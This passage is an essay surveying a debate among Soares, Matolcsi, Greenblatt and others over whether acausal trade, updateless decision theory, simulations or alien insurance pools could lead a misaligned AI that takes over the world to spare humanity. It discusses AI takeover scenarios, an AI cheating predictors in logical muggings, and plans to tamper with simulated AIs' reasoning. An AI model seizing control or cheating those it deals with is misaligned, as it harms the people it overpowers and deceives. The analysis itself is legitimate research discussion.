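Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two kinds of binding. An agent may be able to fix its later acts now, or it may have the willpower to make a plan and always follow it through. A human promise today to hand over ten planets in the far future relies on willpower, since nothing locks in the transfer. An AI that can rewrite its own code may be able to fix its later acts now. Humans might achieve something similar by building their promise into an aligned AI. But Wei Dai opposes building updateless decision theory into AIs, because they might then never give it up.

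A 2009 draft of Meacham's paper discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, due to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. Causal and evidential reasoners both take the two boxes, whatever they see. The predictor expects this, so they usually leave with only $1,000. Someone who takes one box whatever she sees usually leaves with $1 million. An evidential reasoner can do as well if she binds herself to taking one box before she looks.

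A causal reasoner has less reason to bind itself. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor makes its prediction before the reasoner is born, nothing she does can cause the million to be there, so she has no reason to bind herself to taking one box. Similarly, a causally reasoning AI could bind itself to influence humans who might later inspect it, but it would see no point in doing so for the sake of payers whose history split from its own before it was built.

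Some philosophers respond that a theory isn't at fault if it fails only people who can't bind themselves. They are just unlucky to lack a useful ability. Meacham rejects this defence, because it amounts to pointing out that they would be fine in a different situation. As an alternative, he describes "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to do now what it would have bound itself to do at the start. It scores a whole strategy *S* by adding up, over every possible world *w*,

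*c*₀(*w*, given *S*) × *u*₀(*w*),

where *c*₀ is the agent's initial degree of belief and *u*₀ is its initial measure of how good each world is. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. In the evidential form of the theory, an AI that was initially unsure who would win spares Earth, because that strategy has the higher score.

Meacham also gives a second version that keeps the agent's initial beliefs but uses its current values. Matolcsi's later self would pay under the original version, but under the second he would refuse if he had become a total utilitarian. So whether he would keep the promise depends on which version he follows, and the case for updatelessness doesn't settle which one he should follow.

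Critics of such theories ask why anyone should act on initial beliefs they know are out of date. Meacham answers that the objection begs the question if it assumes that acting reasonably means maximizing expected value by one's current beliefs. New information still matters, because a strategy specifies different acts for different situations. He thinks we should judge the theory by whether its advice seems right, and admits that some of it doesn't. For example, the theory implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects that she would probably drink.

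It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. Using the first beliefs an agent actually had seems arbitrary, and an AI built in a doomed branch might have had strong evidence from the start about how things would end. Meacham prefers the beliefs that an agent ought to have with no evidence. Those beliefs would leave it very uncertain who won, which helps the bargain, but people disagree about whether there is one correct set of such beliefs.

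Academic philosophers have been slow to accept the logical family of theories. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory has had trouble gaining acceptance among them. He also thinks the theory is wrong.

### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

Now suppose that the predictor asks for $100 because the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been odd. To a player who hasn't worked out the digit, the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. But once the player knows that the digit is even, a world where it is odd is a contradiction, like one where 2 + 2 = 5, so it can't exist somewhere else.

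Whether humans or a misaligned AI wins could depend mainly on how hard it is to align a superintelligence, not on quantum chance. If alignment was too hard for humans in every branch, then no branch contains humans who can give the AI anything in return for sparing Earth. Even an AI that values all branches would then gain nothing from trading with humans. It would spare Earth for the sake of such a trade only if it ignored what it knew about the difficulty of alignment.

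A clever player can also exploit a careless predictor. When the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the player would do if told that it was even, perhaps by simulating the player hearing this. The simulated player calculates the digit, finds that it is odd, realizes that the request isn't real, and agrees to pay. When the digit is even, the real player calculates this and refuses. The player therefore gets $10,000 half the time and never pays, which averages $5,000, compared with $4,950 for an honest payer. An AI that could tell whether humans ever had a chance might cheat payers in the same way.

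Soares concludes that the predictor must put in considerable effort and reward only players whose decision doesn't depend on the digit at all. The player then has to judge, without using the digit, whether the reward is worth more than being free to use it. Ignoring a distant digit of pi means giving up almost nothing. But Soares would turn down an offer that required ignoring a fact closely tied to one's basic ability to reason, because the player could lose a great deal.

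*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason to pay even so. It considers someone who must write an agent's decision procedure before being able to calculate the digit. A designer who thinks odd and even equally likely will want the agent to pay, even if it later sees a proof that it has lost. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* points out that a smart agent that refuses is going against what its less capable maker would have wanted. It suggests that the agent inherit its maker's ignorance for some purposes. The agent would then pay in the mugging, but would calculate the digit if somebody offered it an ordinary bet.

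An AI might well spare its makers if it inherited their uncertainty about who would win, but there is little reason to expect it to adopt that uncertainty if training failed to give it their goals.

It is hard to say where this should stop. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked whether a rational player should still pay if the digit of pi were replaced by the smallest non-negative integer, or simply by 0. There are also doubts about the whole idea. A comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites a 2023 draft by Martín Soto on the apparent metaphysical impossibility of one form of logical updatelessness. One compromise is for agents to ignore what they have observed but act on what they have calculated. Thinking harder would then never put an agent at a disadvantage. The agent would lose money in logical muggings, but the person who suggested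 the compromise doubted that these would be common.

A commenter under Soares's post quoted a passage in which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered how early a state of knowledge to use when judging policies. He had no doubt that people should commit to something like updateless choice from now on if they can, and he was content to judge policies by what he had known in 2012. He was much less sure about going back to 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments, or to his first coherent state of mind. Going back even further would mean ignoring what his own values were, or basic facts of arithmetic.

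An AI that chose as if it didn't know its own goals might give weight to human goals even without a bargain. The commenter who quoted Christiano saw this as the main hope that decision theory offers, but warned that the idea could be crazy. The advice Christiano gives confidently covers only commitments made from now on, so an AI that first followed it after seizing the world would already know that it had won when it made its commitments.

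### Which AIs would pay

The table assumes that payers can predict the AI, that the AI expects them to pay, and that the only possible payers are human.

| Kind of AI | Humans won in some branches | Humans could not have won in any branch |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons causally and is sure that its world is real | Refuses | Refuses |
| Weighs rewards it doesn't cause, updates, values only its own branch | Refuses | Refuses |
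| Weighs rewards it doesn't cause, updates, values all branches | Pays | Refuses |
| Weighs rewards it doesn't cause, ignores what it has observed but not what it has calculated | Pays | Refuses |
| Weighs rewards it doesn't cause, ignores both | Pays | Pays |

An AI could also move from one row to another. In an interview published as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano argues that the dispute over updatelessness is largely about words. He says that even people who think causal decision theory is correct should not want to build an AI that follows it, because such an AI would do worse. An AI that reasons causally and can edit itself has a similar reason to change its decision theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time and sketch some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

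Christiano also suggests a reason to pay that doesn't require updatelessness. Someone standing at the cash machine might exist only in the driver's imagination, and their choice would then decide whether the real traveller gets a lift. An AI might similarly suspect that it is in a simulation.

Matolcsi relies on this suspicion for AIs that would otherwise refuse. He thinks other participants are far too confident that the first AI to take over will be an ideal updateless reasoner, and he sees a decent chance that it will be closer to a causal reasoner.

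## Whether enough nearby branches survive to pay

An AI that is willing to trade still needs a partner, and the obvious partners are humans in the branches where humans won. The value of their offer depends on how much measure those branches have. In the toy case, those branches had as much measure as the branch where the AI won. If they have only a billionth as much, an offer of ten planets is worth a hundred-millionth of a planet to the AI.

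### What a 20% chance means

After a reader of his 2022 post suggested trading with the branches where humans align a superintelligence, Soares said that giving humanity a 20% chance of success does not imply that humans succeed in 20% of branches. He guessed that nearly all branches starting from the present go the same way, and that the 20% reflects ignorance about which way that is. As an analogy, he said there is probably more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can travel faster than light, but nobody expects one photon in every billion to do it.

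*Quantum Immortality* gives the example of a person who will live through the night if seven coins all land heads, or if they have correctly guessed the tenth digit of pi. If quantum chance decides the tosses, all seven land heads in one branch out of 128. As far as the person can tell, the guess has a one in ten chance of being right. But pi is the same in every branch, so a given guess is right in all of them or in none.

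Success at alignment could depend on both kinds of uncertainty. Chance may decide an election, a war or the fortunes of a laboratory, while the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence is the same in every branch, like the digit of pi. Human competence falls in between, since it could differ a lot between branches that split long ago but hardly at all between those that split last week.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) makes the same distinction with a bill before a city council. A campaigner might give the bill even odds because the members are undecided, or because they will follow the mayor, who has already decided, and she doesn't know which way. The essay then applies this to reruns of human history from today, with tiny changes that nobody would notice. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of survival need not think that humanity survives in half the reruns,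 and Forethought suspects that the true share is closer to 0% or 100%. Forethought doesn't think survival was ever guaranteed, though, because humanity has already come close to nuclear catastrophe.

Low odds of human success aren't enough to rule out the trade. If humans succeed in 1% of branches, they fail in 99 branches for each one where they succeed. An AI that values resources linearly would therefore give up a planet in each failed branch in exchange for more than 99 planets in the successful one. A civilization with billions of galaxies could easily offer that many.

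### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares considered a far more lopsided case, in which humans would have survived only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone differently. The surviving branches then have 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, of the measure of the doomed ones. If the survivors gave away everything they owned, the AI would value the gift at that fraction of a reachable universe. Soares estimated that this would hardly be enough to trade for one star for each doomed branch.

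His other figure, that a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, gives a slightly different threshold. At 75 tosses, the survivors could still offer about 26 star systems per doomed branch. The offer falls below one star system at just under 80 tosses.

| Coin tosses separating survivors from the doomed | Doomed measure per unit of surviving measure | Share of survivors' wealth needed to match one star |
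|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000 | 10⁻²¹ |
| 33 | About 9 billion | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 50 | About 10¹⁵ | One billionth |
| 75 | About 4 × 10²² | 4% |
| 80 | About 10²⁴ | 120% |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | More than a million times all of it |

The number of reachable stars gives a rough check on the threshold. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach. The shell lost each year is one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable sphere's volume, so the sphere should contain about 16 billion galaxies. At a hundred billion stars each, the threshold would be about 70 tosses. Each toss halves the survivors' measure, so even a thousandfold error in the number of stars moves the threshold by only about ten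 tosses.

The number 75 marks the point where survivors would have too little to offer for the bargain to work. Soares guessed that survivors whom the doomed would recognise as themselves are much rarer than that threshold. As a very rough rule, he suggested that saving a population that comes nowhere near solving alignment might take as many tosses as the number of bits needed to describe an aligned AI, given what those people already know.

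### How far back the branches split

The number of tosses needed depends on when they happen. According to a comment on *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a quantum event seems less likely to sway a decision the closer the two are in time. Small differences grow over time. Random molecular events affect how DNA is shuffled when eggs and sperm form, so branches that split decades ago contain different people, who make different decisions.

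Soares therefore described a trade-off in which branches that split off from ours earlier survive more often, but the people in them are less like us and have more doomed branches to consider.

| When the branches split | Who the survivors are | Whether enough survive to buy a star |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI's factories are already closing in | The same people, with the same memories | Soares: almost certainly not |
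| A few years before | The same people, with a few different memories | Soares: probably not. Matolcsi: yes |
| Fifty years before | Many of the same older people, but different younger ones | Soares: very likely. Matolcsi: yes |
| Two centuries before | Nobody now alive | Matolcsi: yes. Soares expects the odds to improve with distance |

Some of the disagreement under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* came from confusion about when branches split. Soares had written about branches that split at the last minute. Matolcsi took this to mean the last sixty seconds, but Soares meant whatever date Matolcsi thought was relevant.

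They also differed over who counts as the same person. Matolcsi said that in most branches starting now, someone with his memories and his identity card will exist in two years and will want to save the other versions of him. Soares thought people apply a stricter standard. He had seen a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat and mourn that somebody else, in the other branch, would get to eat it.

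Matolcsi pointed out that the number of survivors grows along with the number of doomed civilizations, so only the ratio matters. Soares worked through a case where one branch in a billion survives. The survivors toss 30 quantum coins to pick one of the billion doomed civilizations, and spend a millionth of their wealth on it. Since survivors in different branches pick different civilizations, each doomed branch gets help worth about 10⁻¹⁵ of a reachable universe, or a billion stars by Soares's figures. He objected to this scheme because he thought survivors would struggle to work out which civilizations had really existed.

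Soares doubted that humans succeed in even 1% of the branches that have split off in the last 12,000 years. The bargain can still work at far less than 1%, provided that survivors in distant branches care enough to give up resources for ours. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought that people in branches that split off 35 years ago would care a good deal, because many of them are over 50 and have counterparts here. He guessed that they would value saving our branch at least a tenth as much as saving one that had barely diverged from theirs.

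The date when the branches split also affects whether anything people do now contributes to their rescue. Matolcsi argued that a decision by people alive today to pay if they win is evidence that their luckier counterparts will pay too. Soares likened this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says that he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison if the rescuers come from somewhere like dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional, far more competent version of Earth. He rejected it if they are genetic copies of people alive today, because the copies' decisions should be fairly strongly correlated with ours. He asked whether, if survivors were astronomically rare among recent branches but one in a million among those that split 40 years ago, he should simply get people over 40 to promise to pay.

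### The value of one person's work

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought Soares's view of recent branches clashed with his choice of career. Soares works on AI safety, so he presumably thinks his work might change the outcome. But quantum chance helped decide whether he was born, so if his existence affects the odds of survival, quantum chance affected them too.

Greenblatt guessed that Soares was 35 and supposed that without him the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. If Soares thought the figure was far lower, his choice of this work would be a little surprising. One quantum coin toss 35 years ago could have decided whether somebody equally useful was born. A single well-placed toss can therefore change the risk by one in ten billion, which is nearly four trillion times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵. Another 74 tosses remain after that one.

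The argument also works for branches that split ten years ago. Ten tosses might change the weather, or which children were born, in a way that saved Soares from an illness and gave him an extra week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it would lower the risk by about one in ten trillion. Only one branch in 1,024 has all ten tosses land the right way. The product of the two figures is about 10⁻¹⁶, which is millions of times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵.

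Matolcsi made a similar case for a single year. He thought that anyone as important to the field as Soares has at least a 0.1% chance each year of dying, becoming seriously ill or losing their career to a scandal, and that people lose weeks of work to lesser mishaps. A year from now, a branch at the luckiest tenth should therefore have had about 0.01 years more work from such people than a typical branch. But if only 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches survive, the chance of success can differ between those two branches by no more than about 2⁻⁷². Matolcsi concluded that a full year of Soares's work could lower the risk by at most 2⁻⁶², or about one in five billion billion. He said that might still be worth doing with the whole future at stake, but that if the true figure were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, Soares should work on malaria instead.

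A simple model from Forethought shows why effort achieves little when the odds are lopsided. Let *p* be the share of reruns that turn out well. If a unit of effort always shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same small amount α, it changes *p* by about α*p*(1 − *p*). The effect is greatest when *p* is 0.5, where *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. Suppose instead that *p* is either 0.001 or 0.999, with equal probability. Someone who didn't know which would still give a 50% chance of success, but *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.001 in both cases, so the same effort changes *p* about 250 times less. If *p* were 2⁻⁷⁵, the effort would change almost nothing.

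### Soares's answers

Soares largely agreed about the longer timescale. He thought 75 tosses were very likely enough if they started 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. His best guess was that they weren't enough starting from 2024, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and expected that a good argument could change his mind. He would not be shocked if the doomed outnumbered the survivors by 2⁷⁵ to one. That would only mean humanity had been more than "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from a different result.

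He also denied that lopsided odds would make his work pointless. He asked whether people in a fully deterministic universe, who didn't know if it would survive, would give up on it just because the answer was already determined. Their decisions would help determine that answer, so they would still have reason to try.

This is a good reason to keep working, but it doesn't explain how survivors could be so rare. If Soares's work matters and chance could have kept him from doing it, then chance matters too. He came closer to an explanation when he said that his choices matter only in worlds whose survival depends on them, and that he acts for those worlds.

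Suppose there is a 1% chance that the outcome is close, in which case his work lowers the risk by one in a hundred million, and a 99% chance that it is too lopsided for his work to make a difference. On average his work lowers the risk by one in ten billion, which is Greenblatt's figure. Yet it is 99% likely that recent branches nearly all go the same way. Greenblatt admitted that he had averaged over different possible facts about alignment, when he needed the spread of branches given the actual facts. He wasn't sure how to repair the argument, but still thought it was roughly right.

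I think the argument shows that Soares can't be confident that survivors are as rare as 2⁻⁷⁵ in every world he considers possible, but it doesn't show that they are more common than that in the worlds where humans lose.

Even if humanity survived in one nearby branch in ten billion, that might be too few for a trade. Those branches could offer a great many stars, but Greenblatt called that fraction "rough from a trade perspective". By Ord's figures, if sparing humans delayed its expansion by a year, the AI would lose one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe, which is more than the surviving branches could make up with everything they had.

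### Hard everywhere or easy everywhere

A mixed case shows how much depends on what the AI takes into account. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard everywhere and a 50% chance that it is easy everywhere. Humans succeed in only 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches if it is hard, and fail in only 2⁻⁷⁵ if it is easy. Wherever they succeed, they offer ten planets to AIs that spare their makers.

An AI that ignores whether alignment is hard judges the policy of sparing humans by the original odds, so it gains 4.5 planets on average, as in the toy case with two equal branches. An AI that knows alignment is hard gives up one planet and expects 10 × 2⁻⁷⁵ planets in return, which is practically nothing.

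| What the AI takes into account | Offer needed from each successful branch |
|---|---|
| Ignores whether alignment is hard | More than 1 planet |
| Knows that alignment is hard everywhere | More than 3.8 × 10²² planets |
| Knows that alignment is easy everywhere | More than 2.6 × 10⁻²³ of a planet |

If alignment is easy, few humans fail at it, and rescuing them takes very few resources. But nearly all the humans who need rescuing live where alignment is hard, and there an AI will accept an offer small enough for humans to make only if it ignores that difficulty. The humans who give up resources must likewise ignore the fact that alignment is easy, just as the player must ignore the digit of pi in that version of counterfactual mugging.

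The odds don't have to be even. Greenblatt understood Soares to put the chance of a takeover at about 85%. An AI that judged the policy by those odds would accept any offer above 5.7 planets. Another participant argued that superintelligences looking for good deals would often reason this way, and so would discount human offers by roughly the 15% chance of success rather than by 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares suspected that competent civilizations would find better uses for their resources.

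An AI might also not know whether alignment is hard. One commenter argued that it would need evidence, for example about how intelligent humans are, to be sure that they had no chance, whereas Matolcsi's scheme requires it to commit before investigating much. The reply was that superintelligences trading acausally can take as long as they like to work things out.

But the AI's own takeover is already strong evidence. In the mixed case, a takeover is 2⁷⁵ times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. An AI that updates on having taken over will therefore be almost certain that alignment is hard, even without researching the question.

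Simulations can weaken this evidence. If alignment is easy, the successful humans can simulate worlds where an AI takes over, and the AIs in those simulations will see exactly what an AI sees in a real takeover. With one such simulation in each successful branch, an AI that sees itself win should still think the two cases equally likely. Sparing humans then gains the AI 4.5 planets on average, even if it reasons causally.

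A deal is also possible under less extreme beliefs. Suppose that, after taking its victory into account, the AI sees a one in a million chance that a thousandth of branches survive, and otherwise expects to receive nothing. It should still accept an offer of more than a billion planets, a tiny fraction of a universe with 10²⁴ star systems. An AI certain that a thousandth of branches survived would accept about a thousand planets, so the AI's doubts make the required offer a million times larger.

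Matolcsi suggested ways to keep such doubts from becoming certainty. Payers could simulate humans who are less competent and worse coordinated than we are, so that an AI whose makers seemed hopeless would suspect that more capable humans were simulating it. They could also interfere with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it wrongly concluded that humans had almost no chance. A real AI that reached the same conclusion then couldn't be sure that its calculation was sound. Matolcsi had mixed feelings about this second idea because he wasn't sure that tampering with simulated minds was ethical.

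## Alien civilizations as payers

If humans who kept control of their world are too rare to offer an AI enough to spare Earth, the offer has to come from another civilization. In recent branches, human survivors may fall below the threshold of 75 coin tosses. Aliens might be much better than humans at building AI, so some of them could have succeeded even if nearly every version of humanity failed. Defenders of the bargain therefore came to rely less on nearby human branches and more on a pool of all civilizations that face the same danger.

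In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt supposed that evolved life keeps control of 1% of everything, weighted by measure, and uses a millionth of its share to save aliens. That would make a hundred-millionth of all resources available for rescues. Soares was willing to assume the 1%, but he expected aliens to use the resources on their own kind and saw no reason in decision theory for them to rescue foolish strangers. Greenblatt conceded that the case for rescuing one's own species was clearer, but proposed the insurance pool as a reason to rescue strangers too.

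The insurance pool relies on an idea from political philosophy. *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) points out that a king has little reason to sign an agreement against oppression, because he can oppress many people and almost nobody can oppress him. John Rawls's solution was to ask what people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew who they would be. A future king would sign, because he might turn out to be a peasant. Members of the pool likewise join before they know whether they will win or lose, and the winners pay only for losers that would have paid if they had won.

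### Three planets

Greenblatt's example has three inhabited planets of equal measure, each with an independent 50% risk of an AI takeover. The people on each planet would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed, and everybody knows this. They agree that people who keep control of their planet will pay the AIs that take over the others to spare their makers.

The agreement raises the chance that each planet's people survive from 50% to 87.5%. With it, they die only if all three planets lose, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. In return, each planet gives up at most a thousandth of its future, and only if it wins.

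If only one planet wins, it can offer each of the two AIs 1/2,000 of its resources. By Ord's figures, that is more than two million times what an AI would lose from a year's delay. Greenblatt also put the planets in a single universe, where they could eventually trade in the ordinary way, so this version doesn't require an AI that cares about places it can never reach.

The 87.5% figure assumes that the AIs learn whether anyone kept control before they decide what to do with their makers. An AI that had to decide sooner would know only that its own makers had lost control, and would see a 75% chance that at least one of the other two planets had kept it. If the payment was large enough, that chance would be enough for each AI to spare its makers, so everybody would live even if all three planets lost control.

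### When planets fail together

The gain is smaller if the planets tend to share the same fate. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy everywhere. Where it is hard, each planet falls with probability *h*. Where it is easy, each falls with probability 1 − *h*. The overall risk to each planet is still 50%. In a pool of *n* planets, the chance that the people on any one of them are spared is

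1 − ½(*h*ⁿ + (1 − *h*)ⁿ).

The last column of the table assumes that every winner gives a thousandth of its resources. It shows how much a large pool could then offer for each lost planet where alignment is hard, as a share of one winner's resources.

| Chance of falling where alignment is hard | Spared in a pool of 3 | Spared in a pool of 100 | Spared in a pool of 1,000 | Offer per lost planet |
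|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1/1,000 |
| 90% | 63.5% | 99.999% | Almost 100% | 1/9,000 |
| 99% | 51.5% | 81.7% | 99.998% | 1/99,000 |
| 99.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% | 81.6% | 1/999,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Nothing |

A larger pool of civilizations can make up for a good deal of correlation between their outcomes, because only a few need to succeed. But each one that succeeds must then give up resources on behalf of more that failed, and a larger pool doesn't help if they all fail.

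Soares feared that the truth lies near the bottom of the table. Much of his expectation of doom came from the possibility that dath ilan could solve alignment but Earth is nowhere near solving it. In that case, aliens who looked as badly prepared as humans would fail too, and pooling with them would be little better than pooling with all the human branches of the last 12,000 years.

Greenblatt asked Soares to consider every civilization that looked about as competent as ours. If Soares put humanity's risk of an AI takeover at about 85%, he should give each of them similar odds. Even in the worst tenth of the cases where humans lose, Greenblatt thought more than 0.1% of these civilizations would keep control. If exactly 0.1% did, they could together offer about a millionth of a reachable universe for each lost planet, still many trillions of stars.

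Greenblatt was more hopeful. He put the risk of a takeover at 35% and guessed, without having thought about it carefully, that 30% of similar civilizations would survive even in the worst tenth of cases. Neither of them had any evidence from other civilizations, so they mainly disagreed about how much luck and small differences matter when the problem is hard.

### The smoker with a tumor

Soares also doubted that competent civilizations would join, because they could find out that they were fairly safe just by thinking a little longer. He compared Earth to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumor in his throat. Other people might give him money, but they wouldn't share an insurance pool with him. If he argued that they would all have wanted to join before anyone had checked for tumors, they would answer that they don't smoke.

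Greenblatt replied that the man should have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people in which every child has a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. A child who promised a millionth of that fortune could get very good health insurance in case they didn't get the galaxy. Many people would accept this deal, and the insurer would profit.

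He saw the choice as a version of counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi that the player could easily look up. Suppose each of the three planets could think for a while and learn that its risk is either 99.99999% or one in a billion. A planet that learned its risk was low before joining would stay out, because joining would mean giving up a thousandth of its future to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. No planet would then give up anything to save the ones at high risk. Before any of them knows its risk, all three are better off joining.

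People buy life insurance when they are young, but they don't insure themselves at birth against a low income. Greenblatt attributed the lack of such insurance to irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, which is the tendency of people at higher risk to be keenest on insurance. Adverse selection is a serious problem for the pool. The pool needs members whose fates differ, or they will all fail together, but the more obviously they differ, the easier it is for the safe ones to see that they don't need insurance.

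Matolcsi extended the pool to cover the size of each civilization's universe. A young civilization doesn't know how its universe compares with others, so those that turn out to have large ones could rescue those with small ones. He recognized that this can break down in the same way. Once a civilization learns that nobody has a larger universe, it can't hope to be rescued, so any help it gives is charity.

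### The fine print

Soares then set out the pool's terms as he understood them. Each civilization promises a millionth of its resources to pay misaligned AIs, and in return the winning civilizations will pay any AI that it releases by mistake. But the offer is valid only if the civilization doesn't base its decision to join on its own competence.

He was unwilling to ignore competence because, unlike a distant digit of pi, it is closely tied to a civilization's ability to reason. An offer that becomes void if the buyer thinks too hard about it looked to him like an attempt to cheat somebody. He thought that humans were "kinda trying to wish ourselves into a healthier insurance-pool", and that competent civilizations would be right to look for better deals.

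Greenblatt answered that nobody needs to be fooled. If Soares gives humanity a 15% chance of keeping control, humanity could be one of the civilizations that pays. The others are equally uncertain, so each might end up paying or needing help. A civilization with an 80 or 90% risk of losing control would have to promise more than a safer one, but it would still gain if its people cared a lot about not dying. People don't have to work out the details now, since only the civilizations that keep control have to carry out the deal.

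Another participant pointed out that the payer would be the aligned AI that a successful civilization builds. Its makers' competence may be part of how they reason, but it isn't part of how the AI reasons. The AI could use everything it knew about its makers' history and ignore only the mathematical facts that determine whether people with such a history succeed at alignment, much as it could ignore a digit of pi. This answers the worry about competence well, but it doesn't explain why the makers, once safe, would want their AI to ignore those facts.

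### Better uses for the money

Even a civilization that wants insurance may not spend much on strangers. Soares gave the example of a competent civilization in which a few rogues might stage an uprising and launch an AI too early. The civilization could work out exactly what that AI would want and offer it a deal directly. He expected such opportunities to use up the whole insurance budget before anyone considered Earth, except out of charity.

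Greenblatt thought this test was too narrow, because he was claiming only that wiser people in the future could find some arrangement that greatly lowers the risk of being killed, not defending one exact contract. Since sparing people takes so few resources, there should be large gains to share.

The participant who had identified the aligned AI as the payer added that insurance needn't compete with other spending. People who badly want to survive will accept terms that lose them resources on average, so whoever insures them makes a profit and can sell more policies. But a civilization seeking safety itself may prefer partners it knows exist, because a partner that never succeeded can't rescue anybody.

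### Recreating the dead

Soares suspected that distant members of the pool wouldn't pay the AI at all. They could instead simulate the people it had killed and let them live on in the simulation. They would then avoid having to deal with the killer, and working out whom to recreate might be no harder than working out what the AI wants.

Another commenter proposed much the same idea as a simpler version of Matolcsi's scheme. Aligned AIs would simulate many possible worlds, find humans who were about to die from any cause, and bring them out to live in the real world. This scheme would not require a misaligned AI to predict or accept anything.

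Matolcsi wanted people on the original Earth to keep living. One critic asked why anyone who cared about survival in this sense wouldn't let an AI kill everybody instantly and painlessly, and then simulate the same people elsewhere. Matolcsi admitted that his position was probably incoherent. But he still gave the common-sense part of his moral outlook far more than a hundred-millionth of the weight, which was enough for him to give up a few planets.

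Soares also doubted that the AI would care about distant payments, drawing on the idea of rescue simulations. A person about to be in a car crash expects to wake up injured, if at all, rather than in a distant simulation. If such a rescue doesn't feel real or relevant to people, he argued, it may not feel that way to the AI either. The AI might toss quantum coins and spare humans in only a tiny share of branches. If the pool's offer were worth only a millionth of what the AI would give up by sparing them, it could toss 20 coins and spare them only if every one landed heads.

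However, the comparison doesn't fit every AI. People may reject a distant copy because they want their own lives to continue, but an AI that wants paperclips anywhere has no similar reason to reject distant paperclips. It would still discount them because the payers have small measure or might not pay.

### Contract and kindness

An alien civilization might save humans because of an insurance agreement or because it is kind. Under the agreement, it helps only those who would have done the same, so it must work out what humans would have done if they had aligned their AI. A kind civilization can help without this condition and without being updateless, even if the people it helps never thought about the bargain.

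Soares noticed that people who say they would rescue aliens from a misaligned AI rarely add "but only if they would have rescued us". He took this as a sign that their motive is kindness, and expected many alien rescuers to share it. He had also argued that distant payers would waste nearly all their offers on civilizations that never existed, leaving almost nothing for real ones. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he withdrew that argument and accepted that the share of aliens acting from obligation was "not vanishingly small".

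Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to secure human survival. His wild guess was that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the danger and a 20% chance on Soares's. Insurance would add little if kind civilizations were already paying enough.

The aliens' motive for paying doesn't matter to an AI that only wants to be paid, but it affects what humans can do now. If the aliens pay because of the agreement, being willing to rescue others could help humans qualify, whereas a kind civilization might save them regardless.

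### Later proposals

All these arrangements need some civilization to have won. Knight Lee's *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) describes a scheme meant to protect the weak even if mathematics seems to prove that they always lose. Simulators would edit the minds and observations of simulated beings so that false mathematics appeared correct, in order to convince one kind of being that it was bound to rule.

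In one of Lee's examples, the rulers are a group of old women who have mastered magic. Whenever they try to work out from first principles how their world operates, the simulators make them believe that magic is mathematically necessary. If they notice a contradiction, the simulators rewind their thoughts and edit out the discovery. If the women are kind to weaker people, they receive extra resources in the real world. If they are cruel, they become ordinary citizens there, and actors secretly replace anyone they try to torture.

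A misaligned AI that had proved humans could never win would have to consider that its proof might be part of such a test. Lee thought this might be only a remote possibility, but enough for the AI to give a billionth of the universe to weaker beings. That would be ten trillion stars, based on Lee's figure of 10²² stars in total.

A commenter objected that human plans to run such tests are poor evidence that anyone else runs them, particularly if humans are only trying to influence an AI. The commenter argued that a civilization that had never faced an alignment problem would have no reason to run them. Lee answered that any conflict in which one side fears total defeat could provide a reason.

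Matolcsi mainly doubted that the AI could tell what the testers wanted. They might care about octopuses, or they might be crystal people who want nobody to break rocks. Lee suggested that the AI could be kind to all weaker agents, since there is plenty of room. Matolcsi replied that there might not be enough room if the AI had to consider every possible meaning of "agent", including meanings that cover agents that don't exist yet. An AI that doubted logic couldn't even assume that simple guesses about the testers were the most likely. He thought such trades were worth trying eventually but might not work at all.

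Matolcsi preferred to begin with a small group that most of its members would recognize as natural. His example was the winners of the AI race, both humans and misaligned AIs, in all the branches that have split since the release of ChatGPT. Once they had made a deal, they could bargain as a group with the winners in branches that split earlier, and later with beings whose worlds differ in other ways. Each step would be harder because the parties would have less in common and more trouble predicting one another's values. He credited much of this idea to a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

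Starting with recent branches brings back the problem of rare survivors. If humans lost in almost all of them, AIs would make up almost all of the first group, and humans would have little to offer until the group widened.

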